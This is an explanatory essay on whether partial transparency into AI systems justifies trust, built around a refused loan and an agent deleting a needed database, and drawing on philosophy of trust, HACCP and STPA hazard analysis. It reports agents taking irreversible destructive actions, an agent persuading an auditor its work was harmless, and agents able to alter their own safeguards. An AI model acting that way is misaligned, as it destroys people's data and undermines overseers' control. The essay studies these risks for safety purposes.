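# Transparency at the critical points of AI decisions, and whether it justifies trust

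## What does it mean to see into part of an AI decision?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help decide who gets a loan, how long an insurer pays for a patient's care and which commands run on a company's computers. Most of the capable ones use machine learning, in which a program derives rules from many examples instead of developers writing them out. The resulting system may work well without anyone, including its developers, being able to follow how it gets from a given input to a given output. Researchers call this opacity, and they call an opaque system a black box.

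Ethics codes and regulations commonly call for transparency, the availability of true information about how a system works. Transparency is seldom complete. A bank can publish its credit score cut-off even if no one understands how the model produces the scores. An engineer can identify one signal inside a language model without examining the billions of other numbers in it. Partial transparency gives people true information about some parts of a system and none about the rest, and they have to decide how much to conclude from it.

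### A refused loan and a deleted database

Suppose a man applies to a bank for a car loan. The input is his application form and credit report. The bank's software turns both into numbers, and a model combines these into an internal representation, a set of intermediate quantities that predict repayment better than the raw entries do. One of these quantities may amount to an intermediate judgement, such as that his income is unstable, though nobody gave it that label. From these quantities the model computes a score, say 571. The bank has set a threshold of 600, so the software refuses the loan and sends a letter. A loan officer may be allowed to overrule the refusal, and the applicant can accept it or appeal.

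The score, the threshold and the officer's sign-off are decision components, meaning separable parts of a system that help determine what it does. Some components are much easier to read than others. Anyone at the bank can look up the threshold, a single number that a manager chose, but the internal representation may consist of thousands of numbers that nobody chose.

The applicant sees less than the bank does. In a sample refusal letter from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the lender tells the applicant that he did not score enough points and lists reasons such as "insufficient bank references" and "type of occupation". Under Regulation B, a US credit rule quoted in the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a lender cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. It must give the principal reasons, and these must be factors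 that the scoring system actually used. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against him.

The second case involves an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Suppose a company gives an agent administrator access to its servers, and an employee asks it to reduce the storage bill. The agent lists the company's databases and finds one that no program has opened for ninety days. It writes a few lines of reasoning, concluding that the database must be an abandoned test copy, and prepares a command to delete it. But the database holds customer records that the accounts department needs once a year, and no backup exists.

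In the deletion case, the mistaken judgement appears in writing, whereas the loan applicant gets no written judgement. A score and a threshold are harder to find than in the loan case. The model produces text, and other software executes part of that text as the command to delete the records. If the company's settings require an employee to approve deletions, that employee can still stop this one. An appeal afterwards would not help, because the records are gone.

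*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reported that the coding tool Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds. Such accidents make up a small share of what agents do. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from late 2025 and early 2026, and found that 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible and that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could see little of the customers' systems around it. The irreversible class also includes actions as mild as emailing a customer.

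### Inside a neural network

The bank's model might be a simple table of points, or it might be a neural network. The agent's model is a neural network in any case. Such a network is a program that passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many small units, or neurons, which owe their name to a loose likeness to brain cells. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and hands on the result, in many designs after replacing a negative total with zero. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂, and a constant b, it computes

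max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

Let x₁ be the number of payments the applicant has missed and x₂ the number of years he has lived at his address. Suppose the neuron's weights for these inputs are 0.8 and −0.5, and its constant is 0.1. For two missed payments and one year, the neuron's activation is (0.8 × 2) − (0.5 × 1) + 0.1 = 1.2. A layer's activations are all the numbers the network computes at that layer for this applicant. They change from one applicant to another, while the weights stay the same.

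During training, an algorithm sets the network's weights. It compares the network's outputs with known outcomes, here whether past borrowers repaid, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in a network that processes images, early layers can come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into patterns such as faces. The network develops a face detector because it reduces the error, without a programmer writing one.

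A large language model is a very large neural network trained on text. It takes in a passage and computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is; software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately gave "sugar cube", while one that used a chain of thought compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean.

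That text is easy to follow, but the model generates it with the same layers of weights and activations that produce the final answer, and only experiments can show whether it accurately describes how the model reached that answer. In an agent, software runs a model of this kind in a loop, passing its text to tools and feeding the results back as new input until the task ends.

### Why the weights alone do not bring understanding

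Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and a court might order a company to hand over those of a closed one. An examiner with the weights and the input has full access and can redo the calculations that led to an output, but this explains very little about the decision.

Model size is one obstacle. According to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), leading models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, the weights and similar numbers a model learns. Reading a trillion of them at one per second, without stopping, would take about 31,700 years.

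The lack of labels is probably the worse obstacle. In ordinary software, programmers usually name the quantities they compute. In the small example above, anyone can check that the activation is 1.2, but nobody can tell from the sum what it stands for. It might track something like financial instability, or equally it might track youth, if younger applicants move house more often. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by age. An engineer could test the neuron on many applicants to find out what it tracks. But a real layer can hold thousands of neurons, the next layer mixes their activations, and a property such as age may be spread across many of them.

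*Brokerage in the Black Box* concludes that opacity is intrinsic to systems of this complexity. That seems right about what a person can learn from reading the raw weights, but it goes too far as a forecast. Having the weights also lets researchers run experiments in which they change one internal number and observe what happens to the output.

Even a complete account of a trained network would leave out how training produced it. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates prediction opacity, which concerns how a network turns inputs into outputs, from learning opacity, which concerns how training arrived at that network. A bank that could explain every score might still not know why training produced those weights.

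### Complexity, secrecy and the reader's training

Complexity is only one reason the applicant cannot understand the refusal. The scholar Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in 2016, as *Data over dialogue* (2025) recounts. Developers may conceal a system on purpose, the person looking at it may lack technical training, or the mathematics may not fit the way people reason. All three can apply to the loan at once. The bank may keep its model secret. If it published the formula, the applicant might not know enough statistics to read it. And if the model is a large network, the bank's own statisticians may be unable to say why it gave him 571.

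Opacity depends partly on the user, a point that *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) stresses. It adds that a person competent to understand a system in principle may fail in practice because the system has too many connections to examine. Institutions face a similar limit. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, where more than 1,250 devices overwhelm the capacity for review.

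*The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (Cofone, 2026) proposes a different remedy for each of these causes: whatever partial disclosure is still possible for complexity, expert interpretation for a lack of training, and someone to test the reasons for withholding for secrecy. Cofone's main example is nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care such as rehabilitation. A US Senate investigation found that the insurer's denial rate for this care more than doubled after the tool went live. According to a lawsuit, roughly nine in ten appealed denials were reversed, but fewer than one patient in five hundred appealed. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered the company to produce internal documents.

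None of those figures requires examining the model's computation, and they are ample grounds for an investigation. But patients with strong cases are probably the most likely to appeal, so the reversal rate does not apply to all denials. The rate also can't show why the tool predicted a short recovery for a particular patient.

Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a system really is too complicated to explain. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that organisations can use opacity to hide choices that serve themselves and not the public, and that they could disclose a good deal about even a technically inscrutable model. Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, makes a similar complaint about AI developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has admitted that "we do not understand how our own AI creations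 work". Salvaggio accepts this about the inner workings of networks, but argues that companies choose their models' training data and standing instructions and could publish those choices.

### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

Writers on AI often use "transparency", "interpretability" and "explanation" interchangeably, but they mean different things in the loan example. The bank makes its lending more transparent when it publishes which items the model uses, what data it learned from and where the threshold lies. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand the model's own computation. A clerk can work out the 571 with a pencil if the model is a table that adds 40 points for a long credit history and subtracts 25 for a recent missed payment, but not if it is a network with a million weights. An explanation is an account, for a particular person, of why a particular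 output came about; here, it is the letter listing the reasons.

A bank can supply any one of these without the others. It may keep a readable points table secret, publish every weight of a network that nobody understands, or send a clear letter whose reasons had nothing to do with the score. Regulation B forbids the last practice, but a lender with an opaque model may not know it is doing this. According to the CFPB circular, the techniques lenders use to extract reasons from such models only approximate the models. The lender still has to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible if the model is hard enough to interpret.

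Sources define "transparency" and related terms differently. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, uses "transparency" only for information about how people design, test and govern a system, and notes that the field has no broadly agreed definitions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the US standards agency NIST uses "explainability" for the mechanisms behind a system's operation and "interpretability" for the meaning of the system's output in light of its purpose.

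### One component or the whole system

Mittelstadt also distinguishes understanding a whole model from understanding one segment of it or one of its outputs. To understand the whole model, a single person would have to follow every step that leads to every possible output, which is practical only for fairly simple models. Understanding a single output takes less, since it can be enough to identify one aspect of the model that led to it, such as a value in the application that tipped the result.

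Nobody can understand the whole agent in the deletion case. Casper and colleagues observe that as agents carry out longer chains of actions, people cannot even approve each action. But the deletion passes through only a few places, and one of them is the permission check that runs before the command. If an auditor can read that check completely and confirm that no deletion gets around it, the auditor knows that the agent cannot destroy a database without an employee's consent, even without understanding the language model. But the auditor cannot tell from the check whether the employee's consent will be based on a true description of the database.

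The bank's threshold is just as readable but much less useful. Every applicant can learn that the cut-off is 600, but any error would be in the part of the system that produced the score of 571, which nobody can read. Being able to read a component is of little use if an unreadable one has already settled the outcome, or if the component is a safeguard that the system can bypass.

The value of partial transparency depends on which component people can see and what they want to rely on the system for. An applicant may want to know that the bank scored him on his own record, and an employer may want to know only that the agent will not erase anything without asking. When, if ever, does true information about one component give such a person good reason to trust a system that is otherwise opaque?

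## When is trust in an AI system justified?

Whether one readable component gives someone good reason to trust a system depends on what trust is and on what they trust the system to do. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) adapted a definition from sociologists' accounts of trust between people, and later writers have built on it.

### Risk and the contract

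In this account, a person can trust a system only if they know that something it does could harm them. Jacovi and colleagues use credit scoring as an example. A loan officer who relies on a score risks lending to someone who defaults, and the applicant risks an undeserved refusal or a higher interest rate than he deserves. An officer who thought the score could not be wrong would have no occasion to trust it, and neither would someone who already knew the answer. Experiments that only ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task therefore do not measure trust.

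People trust a system in order to anticipate what it will do when the outcome is uncertain. They cannot anticipate everything, so they always trust it to behave in some particular way. Jacovi and colleagues call this expected behaviour a contract, whether or not it is written down. The applicant's contract may be that the bank scores him on his own record, and the bank's may be that people with higher scores default less often. An employee might trust the agent never to delete anything without asking, but not trust its judgement about which databases are still in use. A contract also depends on context. They quote the researcher Robert Hoffman, who is positive that his word processor will handle simple documents and equally confident that it will crash on long ones.

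Even trust that a model is correct turns out to be more specific than it sounds. Take a model that sorts cases into two classes and is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. It seems to deserve no trust. But its errors may follow a pattern, and an explanation may reveal the pattern. To put numbers on the example, suppose that half of all applicants have long credit histories and that the model is right about 80% of them, but about only 20% of the others. Its overall accuracy is

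(0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.5.

An officer who knows the pattern can follow the model for applicants with long histories and assess the rest some other way. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model's correctness means being able to tell which cases it gets right and which it gets wrong.

However, the explanation has not made the model more accurate. Ferrario and Loi point out in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022) that at best it has made the officer's use of the model more accurate. It is then unclear whether the officer has gained a reason to trust the model, or everyone else has gained a reason to trust an officer who uses it.

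### Trust that depends on trustworthiness

A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. People can trust a system that lacks this capability or distrust one that has it. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes the trust. In their example of unwarranted trust, a developer with a large budget produces both an accurate model and an attractive interface. A user who trusts the model because of the interface will not be let down, but would have trusted a bad model with the same interface just as much.

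Under this definition, researchers can test whether trust is warranted by measuring how much people trust a system, changing its ability to keep the contract, and measuring trust again. They might damage the model or replace it with one that is always right. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. A bank could try this by giving some officers a much worse model behind the same screens. If they still accepted scores as readily, something other than accuracy was sustaining their trust. Similarly, an engineer could remove the permission check from a test copy of the agent. An auditor who reads the code would trust the copy less, but an employee who trusts the agent because its paragraphs sound sensible would not notice the change.

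This test is incomplete because, as Ferrario and Loi observe, a causal link does not settle how much trust is appropriate. An officer with extreme confidence in a model may lose some of it because the model gets worse, yet still trust the model too much.

### Reasoning and results

Trustworthiness can affect a user's trust in two ways. One is intrinsic trust, which comes from the system's observable reasoning. The user must understand how the system actually reaches its outputs, and that process must match what the user already regards as good reasoning. A layperson may be able to follow every branch of a small decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, but gains no intrinsic trust from reading it without knowing which questions a specialist should ask.

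However, the user does not have to follow the whole process, so partial transparency can still support intrinsic trust. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a model not base its decisions on the number of commas in a text. Someone who could confirm that a model meets this requirement would know very little about the model, but would have ruled out one bad way of reaching an answer. The agent's permission check can support intrinsic trust in the same way, because the auditor knows what the check should do and can see whether it does it. The bank's threshold supports trust only in the contract that everyone faces the same cut-off, which few applicants worry about.

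Extrinsic trust comes from behaviour. Patients trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses, and users can likewise trust a system that has done well on test cases or in actual use, or that an expert has examined. These users are trusting the evaluation, so the test cases have to resemble the cases the system will handle later, and the measure has to fit the contract. Choosing a measure can be hard even in principle. A bank that wants to show its model is fair must choose among several formal measures of fairness, and no model can satisfy all of them.

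### Trust as not monitoring

Ferrario and Loi define trust by what people do as well as what they believe. In their account, to trust something is to rely on it with little or no monitoring. They describe several physicians who use the same diagnostic system. One believes the system is trustworthy but still checks its results for obvious errors, and so does not fully trust it. Another hardly checks at all, because colleagues spoke well of the system or its screens are easy to use. A third, whose trust is justified, also checks very little, but only after using the system many times, learning its patterns of error and discussing its logic with the engineers.

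Ferrario and Loi also distinguish justified trust from warranted trust. Trust is justified if the person has good reasons for it, but it may still be unwarranted. Suppose an officer trusts the bank's model because a respected auditor reported that it was accurate. The model is accurate, but the auditor mixed up two files and tested a different model. The officer's trust is justified but unwarranted, because the report would have been the same if the bank's model had been bad. Ideally, trust would be both justified and warranted.

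On a demanding reading, the common claim that explainability fosters trust means that an explanation supports a justified belief that the system is trustworthy, and that this belief leads the user to monitor the system less. Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations can do this for the person using an AI system. Explanations do not measure reliability as tests do. Developers may use explanations to find and fix errors, but they can then measure the improved system's reliability directly. Ferrario and Loi think it would be a mistake to trust an explainable model tested on a few datasets over an opaque one that has succeeded on many more, and more varied, cases. Consulting an explanation is also a form of monitoring, as when a doctor checks one before accepting a result.

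Monitoring should continue at the critical points of a decision, meaning the steps whose mistakes nothing later is likely to catch. If trusting an AI agent means no longer monitoring it, a company that makes an employee approve every deletion does not trust the agent with deletions. Making the agent's reasons easier to read helps the employee monitor it, but does not justify ending the monitoring.

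Ferrario and Loi deal with this by considering the software and its user together, as an "AI-user dyad". Patients usually have to trust a physician who uses diagnostic software, rather than the software by itself. In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with an image classifier that is, on average, more accurate than physicians with the same experience. An explanation method highlights the pixels that contributed most to the classifier's answer, which lie far from the skin lesion, so the dermatologist sets the answer aside. The pair is more reliable than the software alone because the dermatologist was willing to doubt the classifier. On this view, the public can trust AI only if it can trust at least some users to remain willing to doubt it.

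In the deletion case, the company's customers have reason to trust the agent and the employee together if the employee can catch the agent's mistakes. The agent's written reasoning may not help much with that, since the sentence that calls the database an abandoned test copy only repeats the mistake. A list of the programs that read the database, with dates going back two years, would help more. Only experiments on users can show whether explanations make people better at catching errors.

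Ferrario and Loi's doubts about explanation are convincing for a trained model, but less so for a component written as ordinary code. Testing a permission check shows that it blocked the deletions someone tried. Reading its code and confirming that nothing bypasses it also covers deletions nobody tested, which gives an auditor a good reason to stop watching for unapproved ones. The employee still has to examine each request for approval.

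### Trust and mere reliance

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting machines at all. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) attributes this argument to Hatherley, among others. On this view, only something with the right motives, goodwill or moral obligations can be trustworthy, and AI systems have none of these. People can rely on an AI system, as they rely on a seat belt, but calling it trustworthy or untrustworthy is a category mistake. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò respond with a definition of trust that doesn't require motives. They hold that a physician trusts a medical AI system if they are willing to rely on it without seeking further information about whether it can do the job.

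*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) analyses trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill or commitment, and treats transparency and testing as rival grounds for the reliance. The dispute over opacity depends very little on how "trust" is defined, because a bank that says it merely relies on its model must still decide when that reliance is justified.

Measures of accuracy can miss the moral side of trust. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, uses Malle and Ullman's distinction between performance trust, which concerns whether a system is reliable and capable, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. A military unit could have good reason for performance trust in a weapon that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles, but no reason for moral trust in it if it takes no account of civilians nearby.

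### The case for requiring transparency

Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, holds that trust requires transparency. To judge people trustworthy, we need to think them competent, but we also need reason to believe that they will act on our behalf, which depends on how and why they do what we ask. For example, an investor committed to fighting climate change may feel betrayed by a competent broker who earns a good return by putting the money into coal. Since nobody can see how an opaque network reaches its outputs, von Eschenbach concludes that it may be reliable but does not meet the conditions for trust. He wants to know the principles behind the network's decisions and does not ask for a complete map of it.

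The loan example shows why this is attractive. If the bank's model predicts defaults well by using house moves as a proxy for age, its accuracy would not reassure a young applicant. Similarly, the agent might cut the storage bill as asked, but do it by destroying records the company needs.

A defender of opaque systems could reply that these are simply further contracts, which people can test for. The bank can compare the scores of older and younger applicants who are otherwise alike. Engineers can plant a database that programs open once a year and see whether the agent leaves it alone. Such tests work for violations that someone has thought of, but nobody had thought to rule out coal in the investor's case. Looking at how a system works can reveal a method that no one would have known to prohibit. This is probably the best argument for transparency, and it is strongest where the contract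 is broad or vague, as when an applicant trusts a bank to treat him fairly. It does not show that every kind of trust needs transparency. If the contract is narrow and tests cover it well, the user may have no further interest in how the system fulfils it.

Von Eschenbach thinks current explanation methods do little to make these networks clear to most people. He recommends improving the trustworthiness of the whole arrangement of people and technology in which an AI system operates.

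### Computational reliabilism

The main rival view holds that evidence from outside the system can justify trust in it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, developed this view, computational reliabilism, for computer simulations. A large simulation has far too many steps for anyone to check, and yet scientists believe its results and often seem right to do so. Durán and Formanek explain this with an idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Goldman's illustration is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good than if an unreliable machine had simply been lucky today. For a simulation or an AI system, the comparison becomes

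P(next result is right | reliable process) > P(next result is right | unreliable process that was lucky so far).

The user then needs evidence that the process belongs on the left-hand side. Durán and Formanek name four sources:

- Verification and validation: developers check that the program correctly solves the mathematical problem it was written for, and that its results match measurements of the real world.
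- Robustness analysis: researchers see whether models built in different ways give the same result, which would make it less likely to be an artefact of one model.
- Track record: users look at the history of successful and unsuccessful uses.
- Expert knowledge: people who know the subject judge the system and its results.

These sources differ in strength. Expert judgement is weak by itself, since experts can be idiosyncratic, whereas verification and validation are often decisive.

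Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the view to medicine. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that hospital staff can be justified in trusting a dose because the system is reliable, even though nobody can follow its calculation. They also object to transparency. Methods for explaining an opaque model often use a second algorithm to describe the first, so people need a reason to believe the second algorithm. If it is also opaque, the original problem remains.

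This is a serious objection to the techniques that lenders use to extract reasons from complex models. It does not affect a permission check or a points table, which people can read without a second algorithm. Computational reliabilism also faces a regress, because a validation study justifies trust only if the study is itself reliable. Durán and Formanek concede that they cannot say where this chain of reliable processes ends. In practice, both sides stop checking at some point, and an auditor can often stop sooner when reading forty lines of code than when checking a large validation study.

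Several recent writers favor the view that opacity need not rule out trust. Thomas Mitchell, in a 2025 article in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that opacity should not entirely prevent us from trusting AI, though he leaves other objections to trusting it open. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, reviews an exchange in which Baron argues that a sound inductive basis can be enough for trust in an unexplainable system and Fan replies that opacity disqualifies it. Robertson finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows. *Of Opaque Oracles* (2025) uses the example of AlphaFold2, a protein-structure model, to argue that scientists may rely on an opaque system if trustworthy researchers have established its reliability for the relevant context.

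Evidence of reliability is unusually easy to get for AlphaFold2, because laboratories can determine a protein's structure independently and compare it with the prediction. It is harder to get for the loan, where the bank may have thorough validation reports but the applicant has never seen them. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* extends the duty to assess a system's trustworthiness to the public as well as to the people who run it, since neither can responsibly assume that the results are correct. If so, computational reliabilism might justify the bank's trust but give the applicant no reason for his. He would still need transparency about how the system was tested, though not about the network itself.

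### When a track record stops applying

A system that has been reliable may not stay reliable. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine a model that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. Patients in one postal district live near a toxic factory, and when a scan is unclear the model rightly treats their address as a sign of severe disease. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the model still uses the address, so some patients have unnecessary surgery. No one can easily tell, because once surgeons have removed a tumour, it is too late to observe whether it would have been harmless. Véliz and colleagues argue that the evidence computational reliabilism relies on would not expose the error, and that only a randomised trial would.

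A system's reliability can vary by place as well as over time. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that Watson for Oncology, a cancer-treatment system, differed in reliability between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

The bank faces almost the same problem as the surgeons. It learns whether borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have, so a wrongful refusal doesn't show up in the model's record. To find such errors, the bank would have to lend to some applicants the model rejects, which is a kind of randomised trial and costs money. If rents rise and reliable young workers start to move house more often, the model may start rejecting them while its record still looks excellent.

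The agent's record may also mislead. Perhaps it has cleaned up a thousand databases without complaint, and in all of them nobody needed the data that had gone unused for ninety days. That is little evidence of how it will handle a database that the accounts department opens once a year. And if the developer replaces the underlying model, part of the record belongs to a different system.

Here transparency and testing support each other. If the physicians in the cancer example knew that the model gave weight to the postal district, they would know which results to doubt when they heard that the factory had closed, without waiting years for statistics. An employee who can see that the agent treats ninety days without use as proof of abandonment can ask whether anything in the company runs once a year. In both cases, people need to know only the one assumption that tied the system's past success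 to particular conditions, not understand the whole model. To find that assumption, they have to know where to look.

Even a track record that carries over justifies only a belief, and Durán and Jongsma argue that a justified belief does not yet justify acting on it. When a reliable system predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection, some physicians will give antibiotics at once, while others will wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups may accept the prediction. If the agent has been right about unused databases 99 times in 100, the employee has good reason to believe that this one is unused. That belief alone does not justify deleting it when no backup exists and making one would cost the company a few dollars.

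## At which points in a decision does inspection matter most?

An agent may take thousands of steps in a day, and nobody can inspect them all, so anyone who wants to rely on it has to choose which steps to inspect. Food manufacturers face a similar choice because they cannot test every hamburger for bacteria. Many of them choose what to check using a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP).

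### Critical control points in food production

NACMCF, a committee that advises the US government on food safety, defines a critical control point in its *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997) as a step "at which control can be applied and is essential" for preventing a hazard, eliminating it or reducing it to an acceptable level. A food preparation process generally has only a few of these points, according to Penn State's *Process HACCP for Recipes*.

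For a factory that makes cooked beef patties, the seven principles of HACCP work roughly like this:

1. Analyse the hazards. Raw beef may carry *Salmonella* and dangerous strains of *E. coli*.
2. Determine the critical control points. Cooking is one, because it kills these bacteria.
3. Set critical limits that separate safe from unsafe operation. The patties must reach an internal temperature of 155°F (68°C) for 16 seconds.
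4. Monitor each critical control point, continuously if possible.
5. Plan what to do when a limit is not met, such as holding back the batch.
6. Verify that the plan is sound and that the factory follows it.
7. Keep records.

The critical limit lets a worker with a thermometer tell whether cooking is under control without knowing any microbiology. But the worker can rely on the reading only because others have already measured how much heat kills the bacteria and confirmed that the oven delivers that much to every patty.

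Monitoring the process often works better than testing the product. Dairies judge pasteurised milk by how hot and how long they heated it, not by testing it for surviving germs. NACMCF explains that reliably detecting low levels of contamination usually takes too many samples, and that a small sample can give a false sense of security. If one carton in 10,000 is contaminated, a dairy that tests 300 has about a 97% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰) of finding nothing.

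Codex Alimentarius' *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (1969), an international standard last revised in 2022, adds that a step is not critical if the factory can control the same hazard later. For example, checking raw beef on delivery is not critical for controlling *Salmonella* if the factory will cook the beef. If two steps control a hazard only in combination, both are critical. If no step can control a hazard, the manufacturer should change the product or the process.

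A "critical control point" in an AI system is a step where someone must apply control, because a later step is unlikely to stop a hazard that gets past it. The term is an analogy when applied to AI, and it is not established in AI research.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Safety researchers have begun to apply a different engineering method to AI, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed. Older methods traced accidents to a chain of failed components and human errors. According to *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), engineers found these methods inadequate as systems grew more complex and came to include software. Parts that each work as intended can still interact badly and cause an accident.

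An STPA analyst begins by identifying losses, the outcomes that the people responsible for a system cannot accept. In the deletion case, that outcome is the loss of the customer records. The analyst then identifies hazards, states of the system that lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. One hazard is that the agent can delete a database that some department still needs.

The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The employee controls the agent, and the agent controls the databases. Commands flow down, and feedback such as server logs and the agent's reports flows up. Each controller has a process model, its beliefs about the thing it controls. If the employee wrongly believes that the database is a test copy, a working approval button will not help.

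The analyst next asks how each control action could be unsafe. There are four ways. For the employee's power to block a deletion, they might look like this:

- **Not given:** the employee does not block the deletion of a database that the company needs.
- **Given wrongly:** the employee blocks a deletion that should go ahead, such as one that privacy law requires.
- **Mistimed:** the employee blocks the deletion after the command has run.
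- **Wrong duration:** the block expires after a day, before anyone has found out what the database is for.

Finally, the analyst works out loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might occur. Even if no part is broken, the employee might block too late because the warning sat in a queue or because company rules require a manager's signature first.

### What researchers found when they applied STPA to frontier AI

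*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses an agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and might leak the company's confidential code. The loss scenarios include managers delaying a shutdown because of commercial pressure, a safeguard failing without anyone checking that it had worked, and the agent persuading the human auditor that its work was harmless. Examining the model alone would probably miss the first two.

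Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss. The evidence is limited because the earlier safety analysis Mylius started from was only a sketch and did not try to be exhaustive. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google, outside frontier AI, in which two engineers found defects while working part-time for five months. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

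In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) expect actions that are mistimed, last too long or end too soon to be especially hard to prevent, because AI systems can act much faster than their human controllers.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They studied a coding agent used inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. One unsafe action they highlight is a stop command that arrives after the agent has done harm. In the documents that give a figure, a human reviews a suspicious session about 30 minutes after it ends. In the accident that Mallett reported, an agent erased a database in nine seconds.

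Carlucci and colleagues used a second method, which looks at how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident. They used it to identify the step where new code enters the company's codebase as one that needs attention. Four sources bear on this decision: the developer's request, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules, and a risk score from the monitoring software. The score may arrive after the decision, because monitoring runs after the session ends. The reviewer also receives the agent's explanation with the code, and may confirm what the agent says it did without judging the code independently.

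The published safety documents name an officer who can approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but they don't name anyone with the authority to pause or restrict its use. A company may have assigned that job without saying so.

These analyses suggest which points to inspect but do not measure how often anything goes wrong. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts could draw a different control structure from the same documents, and Barrett and colleagues know of no method that guarantees finding every hazard.

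### Ranking the points in the deletion case

Carlucci and colleagues do not rank their hazards, because estimating severity and likelihood would require operating data that companies do not publish. Ranking the points in a single case is easier. In the deletion case, the loss is known, and the order of the steps shows which mistakes could still be caught later.

| Rank and point | Severity and reversibility | Would a later step catch an error? | Can a limit be stated and measured? | What has to be visible |
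|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Permission check before a deletion | Permanent loss of records | No | Yes: no deletion without a recorded approval for that database | The code of the check and every route around it |
| 2. Employee's approval | Permanent loss of records | No | Partly: the company can require evidence but cannot easily measure judgement | Two years of access records, the database's owner, whether a backup exists |
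| 3. Agent's access rights | Every database at risk, but the company can withdraw the rights before harm occurs | Yes, if the agent cannot alter the check | Yes: a list of permitted actions | The full list, including any right to change the check |
| 4. Judgement that the database is abandoned | Severe only if the agent acts on it | Only if the employee consults other evidence | Not easily | The assumption behind the judgement |
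| 5. Search for unused databases | Easy to repeat | Perhaps, at approval | Yes: look back at least thirteen months | The period searched |
| 6. Employee's instruction | Easy to correct | Yes, at several steps | Hardly | The exact wording the agent received |

The permission check ranks first because it does well on every criterion. If it fails, no later step can save the records, and an auditor can state exactly what it must do. But the check is only as reliable as the employee's approval, so both steps are critical under the Codex rule on combined controls.

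*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to intervene and enough control to do so. An employee whose approval is required may be able to click "refuse", but if they see only the agent's own description of the database, they have the control without the understanding. The access records should therefore come directly from the server, not from the agent.

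Gaube and colleagues also distinguish this real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns over many tasks and changes the system. An employee who approves deletions one at a time may never notice that the agent treats every database as abandoned after ninety days, but an engineer who reviews a hundred deletions could notice and change the rule.

The agent's access rights could move to the top of the table. Public documents used by Carlucci and colleagues indicate that coding agents inside AI companies can read the code of their own safeguards and can technically try to change it. If an agent's administrator rights let it switch off the permission check, the check is no longer a reliable barrier, and the company has to control those rights first.

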